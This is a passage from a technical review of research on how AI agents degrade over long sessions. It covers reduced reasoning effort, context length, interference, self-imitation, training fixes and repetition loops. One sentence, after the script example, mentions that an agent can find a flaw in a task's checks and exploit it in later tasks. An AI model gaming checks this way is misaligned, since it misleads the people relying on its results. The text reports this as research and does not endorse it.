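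With a long irrelevant text in front of the problem, gpt-oss-120b reasoned 51% less than it did without one, and an instruction to use maximum effort left that percentage unchanged. Accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems. If this carries over to ticket sorting, accuracy will fall mainly on ambiguous tickets. But the tests used short, artificial conversations without tools, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a working agent.

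### A script that stopped at 130 contacts

In one GAIA2 session, an agent needed to go through a phone's contacts, which it could fetch only ten at a time. It wrote a short Python script to collect them and set it to stop at 130 contacts. The script stayed in the agent's home folder, and the agent reused it in later tasks without changing the limit. If a phone had more than 130 contacts, the script would silently miss the rest.

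Scripts like this were common. Opus 4.6 used Python, unprompted, in 2.1% of its tool calls in fresh sessions and 8.9% in long ones. Scripts are useful because they can filter hundreds of records without putting them all into the context. Froger and colleagues looked at 1,574 task attempts in long sessions where a script fetched records page by page. Attempts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for attempts whose script checked that it had retrieved everything.

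The comparison is observational, so the limit may not have caused the whole 9.5-point gap. It pools all the models and tasks without adjustment, and weaker models or harder tasks may have produced more scripts with fixed limits. An experimenter could settle the question by removing the limit from half the scripts and changing nothing else.

In the same way, an agent can find a flaw in one task's checks and exploit it in later tasks.

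### Larger and smaller context windows

An operator might hope to fix these problems by giving the agent more room. Froger and colleagues repeated the programming sessions with a window of a million tokens, so that nearly the whole history stayed in the context, up to about 900,000 tokens. Every model did worse:

| Model | Change from fresh sessions, 200,000-token window | Change from fresh sessions, million-token window |
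|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | −0.8 points | −7.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.2 points | −4.3 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | −6.1 points | −15.1 points |

Effort also fell further, and the reduction grew towards the end of each session. So with a very long history, there was a gradual decline as well as a one-off drop. The result is also evidence that missing details in summaries weren't the main cause of the losses, since the larger window needed hardly any summaries.

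A window of 32,000 tokens forced the harness to summarise GAIA2 conversations often, even within a single fresh task, and fresh-session accuracy fell by 2 to 12 points. Two of the three models now wrote more in long sessions than in fresh ones, because they had to work out again what the summaries had left out. But Opus 4.6 did better on search tasks in long sessions with the small window, solving 88.4% of them against 82.8% in fresh sessions.

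In the programming sessions with the 200,000-token window, the models wrote more per task just after a summary than just before one, relative to what they wrote on the same tasks in fresh sessions. DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote 29% as many output tokens as in fresh sessions in the two tasks before a summary, and 46% in the two tasks after. Opus 4.6 rose from 50% to 60% and GPT-5.4 from 78% to 94%. This suggests that the drop in effort depends on what is in the context at that moment. The extra work brought no clear gain in accuracy.

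### Training an agent inside long sessions

If resizing the window only replaces one problem with another, the remaining option is to change the model. Froger and colleagues did this with Muse Glimmer-30B, a smaller model that coped badly with long programming sessions. It solved 45.8% of the issues in fresh sessions and 25.6% in long ones, and its output fell by about 80%. Unlike the larger models on GAIA2, it declined steadily as the session went on, solving fewer issues, running almost no tests and more often submitting no change.

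Their method, sequential reinforcement learning or *Seq-RL*, starts with the original model working through a series of assistant tasks until it has a history of roughly 100,000 tokens. Only about a quarter of those tasks succeed, so the history contains plenty of failures. The training system freezes this history and has the model continue from it eight separate times, doing the same six new tasks without a reset. The reward for each task is

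*R*ᵢ = 0.85 *r*ᵢ + 0.15 × (average *r* of the later tasks in the same continuation),

where *r*ᵢ is the score for the task itself. The last task counts only its own score. Training then makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely. The second term gives the model a reason to leave its files and notes in a useful state, as well as finishing the task in front of it.

Seq-RL combines a long history with a sequence of tasks, so Froger and colleagues trained other copies of the model with one or neither of these. All the copies trained on the same 9,600 assistant tasks and no programming tasks. The table gives success in long sessions, with the gap from fresh sessions in brackets:

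| Training | GAIA2 search | GAIA2 execution | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% (−3.5) | 84.4% (−1.7) | 25.6% (−20.2) |
| Single tasks, no history | 87.9% (−4.3) | 82.1% (−6.5) | 24.4% (−21.9) |
| Single tasks after a long history | 92.1% (−0.7) | 85.1% (−1.2) | 41.3% (−6.3) |
| Six-task sequences, no earlier history | 90.1% (−2.7) | 85.1% (−3.1) | 36.9% (−10.7) |
| Seq-RL | 92.5% (−0.3) | 86.3% (−0.9) | 42.0% (−6.0) |

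Most of the improvement in accuracy came from training with a long history. Training on single tasks after such a history gave nearly the same accuracy as full Seq-RL, and the remaining differences are within the margins of error. Seq-RL did use 21 to 41% fewer output tokens than that single-task training. The evidence that rewarding later tasks helps is weaker. A version without that reward scored slightly lower in all three settings, but the margins of error overlap.

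Seq-RL worked without restoring the model's effort to the level of a fresh session. On the programming tasks, the trained model still wrote about half as much in long sessions as in fresh ones, but it ran 2.7 test turns per task, against about 1.1 for the untrained model, so it seems to have learned not to skip testing.

The second row of the table shows why choosing models by their fresh-session scores is risky. Ordinary training on single tasks raised success on execution from 86.1% to 88.6% in fresh sessions but lowered it from 84.4% to 82.1% in long ones. However, Froger and colleagues trained only one model, and its large gap on the programming tasks left it more room to improve there than the larger models had.

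### When earlier tasks help

Keeping a session going makes most sense when the tasks share something worth learning and time is short. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* with machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use or predicting a category from a table of data. Each agent worked through three to five related problems, either in one continuing session or with a reset before each, and had 30 minutes per problem to write code, run experiments and choose a final solution. The agents were Opus 5, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3.

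All five found good solutions sooner in a continuing session. Qin and colleagues measured this by averaging the best score so far over the whole 30 minutes, counting zero until the first valid solution. An agent whose first valid solution scores 80 at 15 minutes, and who never improves on it, gets 40. If it finds that solution at 6 minutes, it gets 64. Continuing the session raised this average by between 3.0 points (GPT-5.4) and 21.3 points (Kimi K3).

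The lead in best score, averaged over the five agents, fell from 24.0 points after a quarter of the time to 15.7 at halfway and 1.2 at the deadline. Most of the lead came from getting started faster. Kimi K3, for example, had its first valid solution after 9.5 minutes instead of 18.7. When Qin and colleagues measured time from the first valid solution, only Sonnet 4.6 kept a sizeable lead.

Sonnet 4.6 was also the only agent whose final solutions improved much, by 7.6 points on average, while the others changed by less than one point. But two of the nine problem families, finding equations and forecasting energy data, account for 6.6 of the 7.6 points. The average gain in the other seven was about 1.2 points.

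Agents showed some sign of learning from task to task, which is drift in a helpful direction. On three families of artificial problems, four of the five agents had a larger advantage on every later problem than on the first. But agents also applied old lessons too widely, and relevant information was not enough to prevent it. In a separate test on the energy problems, each task started in a fresh session with written lessons from either the same series or an unrelated one. The relevant lessons gave three of the four agents a better first solution, but those three then progressed more slowly overall, and final results hardly improved.

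These results rest mostly on one continuing run and one reset run per series, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Still, they fit Froger and colleagues' finding that persistence saves work more reliably than it improves answers. An agent with a fixed half hour can use the saved time to improve its solution, while an agent sorting tickets usually moves on to the next one. The ticket-sorting agent may also have little left to learn after the first few dozen tickets, since the categories stay the same. The saving may also be smaller than it looks, because the model reads a longer history at each step of a long session.

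### A hundred changes to one program

Some studies use longer sessions, but these make drift harder to identify. In *StaminaBench*, Sobal, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a small web server and then carry out 100 successive requests, each for five changes. They tested seven open models in six harnesses, using 20 different series of requests. A run ended when the agent could not pass the tests for a request.

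The best combination, the model GLM-5 in a harness called Mini-SWE, got through an average of 6.2 stages without feedback from the tests. An agent with a constant 86% chance of passing each stage would average the same, so this figure alone isn't evidence that the agent gets worse over the session. The work also gets harder, because the program grows to as many as 6,000 lines and an early design mistake can cause trouble much later.

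Sobal and colleagues suggest that agents pay less attention to the original instructions as the context grows. In many failures, the agent did break a rule written in the instructions, such as one about when a field may be empty. But one of their examples of this comes from the first version of the server, before any change request had arrived, so a long history isn't necessary for such mistakes, though it may make them more common.

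Feedback made a much bigger difference. GLM-5 in another harness, OpenCode, averaged 57 stages when it received detailed test results and two chances to correct each failure, compared with 10.7 when it was told only that something had failed. An operator sorting tickets rarely has an answer key to provide such feedback on every ticket.

Some failures came from state that the harness carried forward. The OpenHands harness raised an error if the agent sent the same message four times in a row, and the error stayed in the session and blocked every later request. This ended 13 of 20 runs with GLM-5, even though the model may still have been able to do the next task.

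Sobal and colleagues did not test a new agent by giving it the half-built server and request 40 in an empty session. Doing so would show how much of the difficulty comes from the earlier session's history and how much from the program itself.

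## Why does accumulated context change what a model does?

The text that builds up in a session can affect a model because it is long, because it contains many similar items that are hard to tell apart, or because it gives the model its own earlier answers to imitate. In an ordinary session, all three causes are present at once, since every finished ticket adds length, another similar item and another answer to imitate. Separating them is useful because they have different remedies. Shortening the tickets would help if length were the problem, but would do little about imitation.

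### Length alone

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short problems. The problems included school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming and adding three numbers from a list of fifty. To check that the models hadn't lost the facts, the researchers also asked them to recite each problem. With 30,000 tokens of extra text, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, as well as it did without the extra text. But its accuracy on those problems fell by 24%.

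Du and colleagues then made the extra text less and less distracting. When they used blank spaces instead of essays, both of the small models they tested still lost at least 7 points on every task at 30,000 tokens. When they put all the spaces before the facts, so that the facts were right next to the question, the models still lost up to 20 points. Finally, they masked the extra tokens so that the model could not read them. Only the distance between the facts and the question differed from the short version, yet Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers fell from 97% to 47%. Du and colleagues connect this with models being trained more on some positions in a text than on others.

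At 250 tokens per ticket and answer, 30,000 tokens is only about 120 tickets. But the larger models in the same study coped much better. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, 3 on programming and 1 on the multiple-choice questions, and it still added the three numbers perfectly. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 points on school mathematics. (The published figures for Claude are identical for two different tasks, which suggests a copying error.)

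Newer tests suggest that a long context hurts performance most when the task is also demanding. As inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in *LEAPS* (2026), models' recall stayed roughly the same, but they got steadily worse at tracking a changing state. Their ability to learn a pattern from examples first improved, because strong models could use the extra examples, and then declined. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tests models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. Several models did well on inputs of 128,000 tokens or more, but their performance collapsed when the tasks became harder. Most models in *CL-bench* (2026) solved 25 to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens and 5 to 10% with contexts over 32,000, but the tasks with long contexts may also have been harder.

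In the test most similar to a batch of tickets, length had a small effect. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave 16 models between 2 and 2,000 short items in one prompt and asked for a total, such as the number of positive film reviews. They used only items that every model got right when given one at a time. The share of totals that were exactly correct fell slightly with up to about 100 items and was below 20% for every model at 2,000.

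Chen and colleagues separated the effect of length from that of the number of items by padding the items with irrelevant sentences, which raised their average length from 136 tokens to 326. Success hardly changed, and among prompts with the same number of items, the longer ones did no worse. The padding repeated the same few sentences, so it was easy to ignore, and this part of the study left out the most expensive models. Still, the result is good evidence that an operator gains little by trimming each ticket.

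Totals may be wrong more often with more items, though, simply because one wrong item is usually enough to spoil an exact total. At a constant 99.9% accuracy per item, the total would be right about 82% of the time with 200 items and 14% with 2,000, so the collapse alone isn't evidence of drift.

The one clear change in effort came when Chen and colleagues asked for an answer to each item as well as the total. In 171 of 4,620 trials, models answered only the first items, almost always when there were 500 or more. Only 27 of those replies suggested splitting the work into batches. The omissions are consistent with Rodionov and colleagues' tests, in which irrelevant text cut reasoning short.

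### Interference between similar items

Psychologists call it *proactive interference* when older memories get in the way of newer ones. A person who has just changed their phone number, for example, may keep giving out the old one. Wang and Sun (2025) tested language models for something similar in *Unable to Forget*. They gave each model a stream of updates to 46 named variables, then asked for the latest value of each. If a medical log listed blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125, the right answer would be 125.

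As the number of updates per variable rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell in every model, roughly in line with

accuracy ≈ *a* − *b* ln(*n*),

where *n* is the number of updates and *a* and *b* depend on the model. Going from 10 updates to 20 therefore costs about as much accuracy as going from 100 to 200. The largest models still had fairly high accuracy at 400 updates, while nearly all the medium-sized ones had fallen to zero. Among open models, size predicted resistance to interference, but the length of the context window did not.

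The errors were mostly old values of the right variable. With few updates, a wrong answer was usually the value just before the latest one. With more updates, the models returned much older values, and eventually values that had never appeared.

More updates also make the prompt longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the length fixed and varied only how many of the 46 variables the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two variables and below 5% with all 46. This rules out length as the whole explanation, but reporting more variables also gives the model more work to do.

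*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a cleaner control, replacing the old values with unrelated lines so that the prompt stayed the same length. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect with the unrelated lines and got worse as old values replaced them. In 331 of its 333 errors, it gave an old value of the variable it was asked about. GPT-4o also failed on some prompts with 64 old values, but on none of the equally long prompts without them.

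A language model can copy an old value even when the current one is in its context, because many old values can together outweigh it. The model uses *attention* to set how strongly each earlier token influences the next one, and the attention weights add up to 1. Guo and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the chance of copying a value equals its attention weight. If the current value gets ten times the weight of each old one, its share with *k* old values is 10/(10 + *k*), which is 67% with 5 old values, 14% with 64 and 4% with 256.

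Real models have many layers and can separate values much more sharply than this, but Guo and colleagues found signs of the same competition inside them. When Qwen gave an old value, a simple classifier reading its internal state still assigned the current value a probability of 85% on average, so the model hadn't lost the information. In Pythia-160M, removing the attention components that favoured old values corrected 38% of these errors, while removing random components from the same layers corrected 9%. This is causal evidence, though the most complete version comes from a model far smaller than any an operator would use.

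Newer models have largely overcome the simple form of the problem. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old one on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Newer models still make mistakes on harder versions. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations, most of them about parcels moving between 16 slots or similar handoffs, and asked what was in one slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 9 of 40 logs and Opus 4.8 on 18, though nine of Opus's 22 failures were due to the output limit. Both were right on all 40 when they received the final state directly. However, these logs are more like the running sum than like separate tickets, because each handoff depends on earlier ones.

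Near-identical items are easy to confuse because they share the same fields. Every ticket has a customer, a product, an order number and a complaint, so by ticket 2,000 the context contains 1,999 earlier order numbers that the model could mistake for the current one. Older information also seems to disrupt recall of newer information more than the reverse, as it did in all 39 models in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026).

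A ticket session is easier than these tests in one important respect, because the current ticket is complete and comes last, whereas Wang and Sun scattered the latest values among updates to other variables. Interference should therefore matter most when the answer depends on earlier tickets, such as when the agent must spot duplicates or find a customer's latest address. The false alarms in Serval's ledger, where the model marked new codes as repeats, are consistent with this kind of interference. Quoted messages could be another weak point. When Guo and colleagues moved a mention of an old value, clearly marked as out of date, closer to the question, the share of Qwen's answers that gave the old value rose from 15% to 37%, though GPT-4o made no such errors.

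Wang and Sun found that telling the model to disregard earlier values improved accuracy by less than ten points at 100 updates, and the remaining wrong answers tended to be values given just before the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange worked much better. It consisted of a question about all the values so far, an invented answer from the model, and a new message starting a fresh task. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it did at 30 to 45 without it. An ordinary ticket session already has a similar break after every ticket, because the model answers each one before the next arrives. That may protect the model from some of the interference in these tests, but it also fills the context with the model's own answers.

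### The model's own replies as examples

If a prompt contains three film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and a fourth without a label, a language model will usually label the fourth in the same style. This is *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its context without any change to its weights. *Induction heads* probably contribute to this. They are attention components that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and copy what followed it.

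A session of 200 finished tickets contains 200 such examples. This is often useful, since it keeps the format and the use of categories consistent. But the model wrote the examples itself, and nothing in the context marks the bad ones. If it filed a double charge under "account access" at ticket 12, that ticket is now an example of how to file double charges. Self-conditioning may be partly the same process, in which the model continues a pattern of errors.

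*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) examined real conversations for faults that a model carries over from its own earlier replies. In one conversation, the user asked for code using one method of grouping data and later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting from its earlier code, which introduced a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code. A second model judged that 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14%) had a fault of this kind, such as repeating a false fact or sticking to an earlier task after the user had changed it.

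To test whether length caused the faults, Huang and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. They did this for the 96 faults in the three most common categories, and all 96 disappeared. This shows that the same amount of unrelated text doesn't produce the same faults. The evidence is limited, though, because a false fact can't carry over from text that doesn't contain it, and some of the faults might have disappeared anyway if the model had answered again with its original history. In a separate test on mathematics problems that the user revealed piece by piece, removing the model's earlier replies restored some of the lost accuracy.

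Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, describes lessons from building Manus, a commercial agent. *Manus Context Engineering*, a summary of those lessons, also reports imitation in a batch job, where agents reviewing 20 or so résumés start repeating similar actions even when these no longer suit the case. Manus's remedy is to add small variations to the wording and layout of the records in the context, so that they look less like a pattern to continue. The effect is striking in so short a batch, but the account gives no error rates and no comparison with calls that start with a fresh context.

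Manus also leaves failed actions in the context so that the model can see what went wrong and avoid repeating it. This seems to contradict the evidence that past mistakes cause more mistakes, but feedback may explain the difference. A failed command normally comes with an error message, which gives the model a reason not to copy it, while nothing in the context marks a wrong ticket label as wrong.

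### Cutting the history from twelve rounds to one

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao et al., 2026) is the most detailed study of imitation in agents. Wan, Cao and colleagues call a model's tendency to imitate its own earlier replies *conversational inertia*, and they found an attention pattern that goes with it. When a model writes the fifth token of a reply, it pays unusually strong attention to tokens around the fifth position of its earlier replies, and the same holds for later positions. On a chart of attention between the new reply and an old one, this pattern appears as a diagonal line.

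Attention to earlier replies grew steadily as the history got longer, while attention to messages from the user or environment stayed about level. Length alone doesn't readily explain the difference, because both kinds of text were accumulating.

Wan and colleagues tested ways of limiting the history on eight tasks, including mazes, online shopping, household chores in a text world, and puzzles such as Hangman and Rush Hour. One round is an observation and the model's reply. Their method, *Clip*, lets the history grow to 12 rounds, cuts it to the latest one, and then lets it grow again. They compared it with keeping the full history, keeping a sliding window of six rounds, and writing a summary at each cut. The average scores, out of 100, were:

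| History available to the model | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4 | 48.3 | 64.6 |
| Window of 6 rounds | 64.9 | 58.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries and recent rounds | 68.8 | 57.9 | 67.5 |
| Clip, from 12 rounds to 1 | 68.9 | 59.2 | 71.1 |

Removing most of the history raised Qwen3-8B's average score by more than 14 points. Much of that gain came from mazes, where its score rose from 39 to 83. Summarising old rounds raised the average no more than Clip, which only deletes them. This suggests that much of the benefit of summarising came from removing text.

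Clip and the six-round window give the model about the same amount of history on average, so Clip's four-point lead for Qwen3-8B isn't just an effect of length. Wan and colleagues attribute the lead to Clip's sharp cuts, which break up a repeated pattern in a way that a sliding window can't. Consistent with this, Qwen3-8B's average fell when they kept more rounds after each cut at 12 rounds, from 68.9 with one round kept to 67.1 with three, 62.1 with six and 60.7 with eleven. For Llama3.1-8B, though, Clip's lead over the window was only 0.6 points, too small to mean much.

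A maze experiment gives more direct evidence of imitation. Wan and colleagues started the agent from the same place each time but gave it one of two invented histories, in which it had either moved there efficiently or gone right, left, right, left. After the second history, an agent with a six-round window reached the goal in 2 of 64 attempts, while one using Clip reached it in 21. The four bad moves soon dropped out of the window, but by then the agent had evidently added similar moves of its own. A sliding window can therefore remove the original mistake while the agent keeps repeating it.

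Full history did better in some cases. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 on the household tasks with its full history and 54.5 with Clip. On shopping, it scored 45.5 with its full history and 39.8 with Clip. An agent looking for a mug has to remember which cupboards it has already opened. Sorting separate tickets requires much less of this kind of memory, so deleting history is safer. But it also requires less exploration, so agents that label tickets have less to gain from breaking a habit than agents that get stuck in a maze. None of the eight tasks was a batch of separate items, and even the full histories were no longer than about 60 rounds.

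Wan and colleagues also tried to train the habit out of the models. In *Context Preference Learning*, a model chooses an action twice from the same situation, once with its recent history and once with a much longer one. Training then makes the short-history choice more likely, without checking whether it was better. With 1,000 pairs from each task, this raised Qwen3-8B's average from 54.4 to 59.0 with full history and from 68.9 to 72.5 with Clip. Llama3.1-8B barely changed. Even for Qwen, training raised the average much less than deleting the history did.

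The training reduced the diagonal attention by more than 10%, and Clip reduced it by 7%. Both also improved scores, but that doesn't prove the attention pattern caused the failures. Both could have improved performance in another way, and the pattern could be a by-product of imitation. Wan and colleagues say they have not established the cause. The maze experiment is better evidence that old behaviour affects new behaviour, whatever the attention pattern means.

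### The shrinking share of instructions

A common explanation for drift is that the instructions lose influence as finished work fills the context. Suppose the instructions take 1,500 tokens, and each ticket, with its reply and any database results, adds 800. The instructions make up 65% of the context after one ticket, 16% after ten, and 0.9% after 200 (1,500 of 161,500 tokens).

This share is hard to interpret because a model doesn't divide its attention equally among tokens. One relevant sentence can matter more than thousands of irrelevant ones. Wan and colleagues found that attention to the opening instructions fell as the history grew, and that Clip raised it again. However, when Chen and colleagues more than doubled the length of each item, the instructions' share of a large prompt fell by more than half, but success hardly changed. Raising the share doesn't reliably help either, as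 Serval's poor results with repeated rules showed.

The share also doesn't measure what the rest of the context contains. If the instructions ask for one-sentence replies and the session holds 200 one-sentence replies, the examples reinforce the rule. Rules that rarely apply are probably most at risk. Suppose the instructions say to pass any threat of legal action to a manager, and the first such threat arrives in ticket 201. Only the original instruction supports the right action, while 200 examples show the agent sending an ordinary reply. The agent could therefore break a rule like this late in a run while still following every common rule.

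## When does repetition make a model loop?

A model can loop when each repetition makes the next one more likely and nothing in the task or the settings interrupts it. In a batch of support tickets, this can happen at three scales. In one reply, the model might repeat "I have passed this to our billing team" until it reaches the output limit. On one ticket, an agent might search the order database twenty times with the same query and get the same empty result each time. Across a run, it might send nearly the same apology to 300 customers with different complaints.

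Similar replies to different tickets are the hardest of these to judge, because many tickets need the same answer. Fresh calls also produce similar replies, since the weights and instructions don't change. The similarity is a fault only if the reply no longer depends on the ticket. One likely cause is conversational inertia, in which the model imitates its earlier replies. Settings that act within a single output do little to prevent this.

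### How a repeated sentence traps a model

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a *decoding* rule then picks one. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token. Other rules pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, which a setting called *temperature* can sharpen or flatten. With temperature *t*, the probability of token *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ/*t*) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/*t*),

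where *u*ᵢ is the model's raw score for that token. If one token has a probability of 80% at a temperature of 1 and its only rival has 20%, the favourite gets 94% at a temperature of 0.5 and 67% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the rule becomes greedy decoding.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed that always preferring probable text leads to loops. When GPT-2 Large continued a news story about unicorns using *beam search*, it ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university. Beam search tracks several candidate continuations and favours the one with the highest total probability. They also found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it appears, even if it consists of random words.

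In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) fed a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence 100 times in a row to measure how repetition changes the probability of each word. After "I love oranges. I love", for example, a model gives "oranges" a higher probability than it does after "I love" alone. A single earlier copy of the sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its words. Further copies raised the probabilities again until they levelled off. The effect was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with, which greedy decoding tends to produce.

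Suppose the model has a 60% chance of repeating its last sentence. If it samples its output and the chance stays at 60%, it will repeat the sentence 1.5 more times on average. If repetition pushes the chance up to 99%, the average rises to 99. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely option, which here is the repeat, so it may never leave the loop.

Induction heads, the copying components that help a model learn from examples in its context, can also copy the model's own sentences. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a pair of attention heads in different layers. The earlier head adds to each token some information about the token before it. If the model has just written "billing", the later head finds a token that followed "billing" earlier in the context, such as "team", and makes it more likely to come next. The pair then repeats this process for "team", and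 so on through the sentence.

Copying heads are probably only part of the explanation. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes "repetition neurons". Those in the middle layers tend to detect a repeating pattern, and those in the top layers push the model to continue it. In *Repetition Neurons* (2024), these neurons were in similar layers to the induction heads in Gemma-2B, but not in Pythia-2.8B or LLaMA-3.2-3B. Switching off a few heads is unlikely to stop all copying, because earlier work reviewed in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests that nearly all heads contribute to it.

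Looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved. Holtzman and colleagues expected less looping in tasks such as translation, where the input restricts what the model can write. Picking one of twelve categories restricts the output even more. But many current models reason before they answer, and that reasoning is open-ended even when the answer is a single label.

### Loops in reasoning models

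*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters on 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures. The paper counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

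All the models Pipis and colleagues tested looped at low temperatures, and smaller ones looped more. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looped in 76% of responses, compared with 37% for the 32-billion version. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, whose reasoning it learned from. A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would loop no more than QwQ-32B does, so they conclude that imperfect learning is a key cause.

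Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which imperfect learning could produce loops. In the first, the model can't tell which step would make progress, but always has an easy step available, such as restating a fact. Suppose the training examples take the correct next step with probability 1 − *p* and the easy step with probability *p*. A model that can't distinguish the correct step from *n* − 1 alternatives gives each of them a probability of (1 − *p*)/*n*, while the easy step still gets *p*. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, the correct step gets 14% and the easy one 30%. Greedy decoding therefore chooses the easy step every time, even though the training examples made progress 70% of the time. When they trained small models on a path-finding puzzle with these numbers, the models looped at low temperatures.

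The other explanation is that a model tends to make the same small error whenever a similar choice comes up. On one contest problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. This kind of loop can look like progress for a while because the model does real work between repeats.

Most models looped more often on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its responses to the hardest third of the problems and 13% to the easiest third. In a run of tickets, the risk should be highest on ambiguous ones, wherever they are in the queue, so a loop on ticket 9,000 isn't by itself evidence of drift. But looped text stays in a session's context unless the harness removes it, and it might make another loop more likely, which these experiments don't test.

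Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the smaller models still wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B. Randomness helps a model leave a loop but doesn't improve its choice of the next step. A stronger model may be able to leave the loop and choose a better step. Pipis and colleagues cut one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's responses just before the final loop and had QwQ-32B continue it. QwQ-32B made substantial progress, even with greedy decoding. An operator could pass stuck tickets to a stronger model in the same way, although the experiment covered only one response.

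A model's reasoning may start to loop before any text repeats. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports this pattern in DeepSeek and Qwen models, mostly on tasks that require precise arithmetic or repeated application of a rule. It also tests an early warning based on a cumulative sum, a method that adds up small departures from a signal's normal level and raises an alarm when the total gets too large. Such a warning could save many tokens, but there is no evidence yet that it works on tasks like sorting tickets.

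### A batch job that kept stalling

*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) reports loops in a real batch job at a company in Shenzhen. A model explained the code behind bank transactions, working through them one after another in batches of 20. For each transaction, it traced which parts of the code called which others, described the business rules and wrote code for a flowchart. The model, which Wang and colleagues had adapted to this work but don't name, used greedy decoding.

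Loops affected 8 of 10 runs in one setup and 3 of 4 in another. A normal run took about 28 minutes, while affected runs took between 40 and 160 because the model kept writing until it reached the output limit. (The paper gives 28 minutes as the time for a whole batch in one place and for a single transaction in another.)

The loops took three forms. When writing business rules, the model began with sensible ones, but in the published example it then repeated the same six rules in a cycle, changing only the rule numbers, so that rule 17 matched rule 11 and rule 18 matched rule 12. When listing function calls, it wrote the name of one common helper function seven times, moved on to the next correct name, wrote the helper three more times, moved on again and then got stuck repeating the helper. The published prompt for this task included an instruction to list each call only once. In the flowcharts,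 the model kept writing "endif", the word that closes a conditional block, after it had closed every block.

Loops can affect a high share of runs even if few transactions loop. If transactions are independent and one loop is enough to affect a run of 20, a 7% chance of a loop in each transaction would affect about 77% of runs. Wang and colleagues don't report whether loops became more common later in a batch, and their example prompts contain only the instructions and the current material. The study therefore shows that near-identical tasks can trigger loops repeatedly, but not that the risk grows during a run.

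Beam search, which had caused loops in GPT-2, prevented them here when it stopped early. Wang and colleagues tracked five candidates at a time and ended the search as soon as five were complete:

| Decoding | Runs | Share of runs with loops | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 22 | 77% | 92 minutes |
| Beam search without early stopping | 10 | 60% | 74 minutes |
| Beam search with early stopping | 20 | 0% | 28 minutes |

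Early stopping probably helps because a looping candidate never finishes, unlike an ordinary answer. A model that doesn't loop in twenty runs could still have a true looping rate of up to about 14%. The method also needs about five times as much working memory for the text the model is processing. It didn't take effect at first because the software between the job and the model failed to pass on the settings, so operators should check which settings reach the model.

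Wang and colleagues also retrained the model with *direct preference optimisation*, which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. The worse answer in each pair contained 2, 4, 8 or 16 repetitions. Loops fell from 13–30% of test cases to none for business rules, from 60% to 2% for function calls, and from 45% to none for flowcharts. There were only 25 function-call cases, so the 2%, which equals half a case, may be an average over several tests. Training took 15 to 18 GPU-hours for each type of loop.

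### Penalties and labels that must repeat

A *presence penalty* subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that has already appeared in the output. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a penalty of 1.2 removed the business-rule loops, which had affected 4 of 30 cases in one test and 9 of 30 in another. It didn't remove the other two kinds of loop. One possible reason is that the penalty is the same for the second "endif" as for the fiftieth, while the model's tendency to repeat gets stronger with each repetition.

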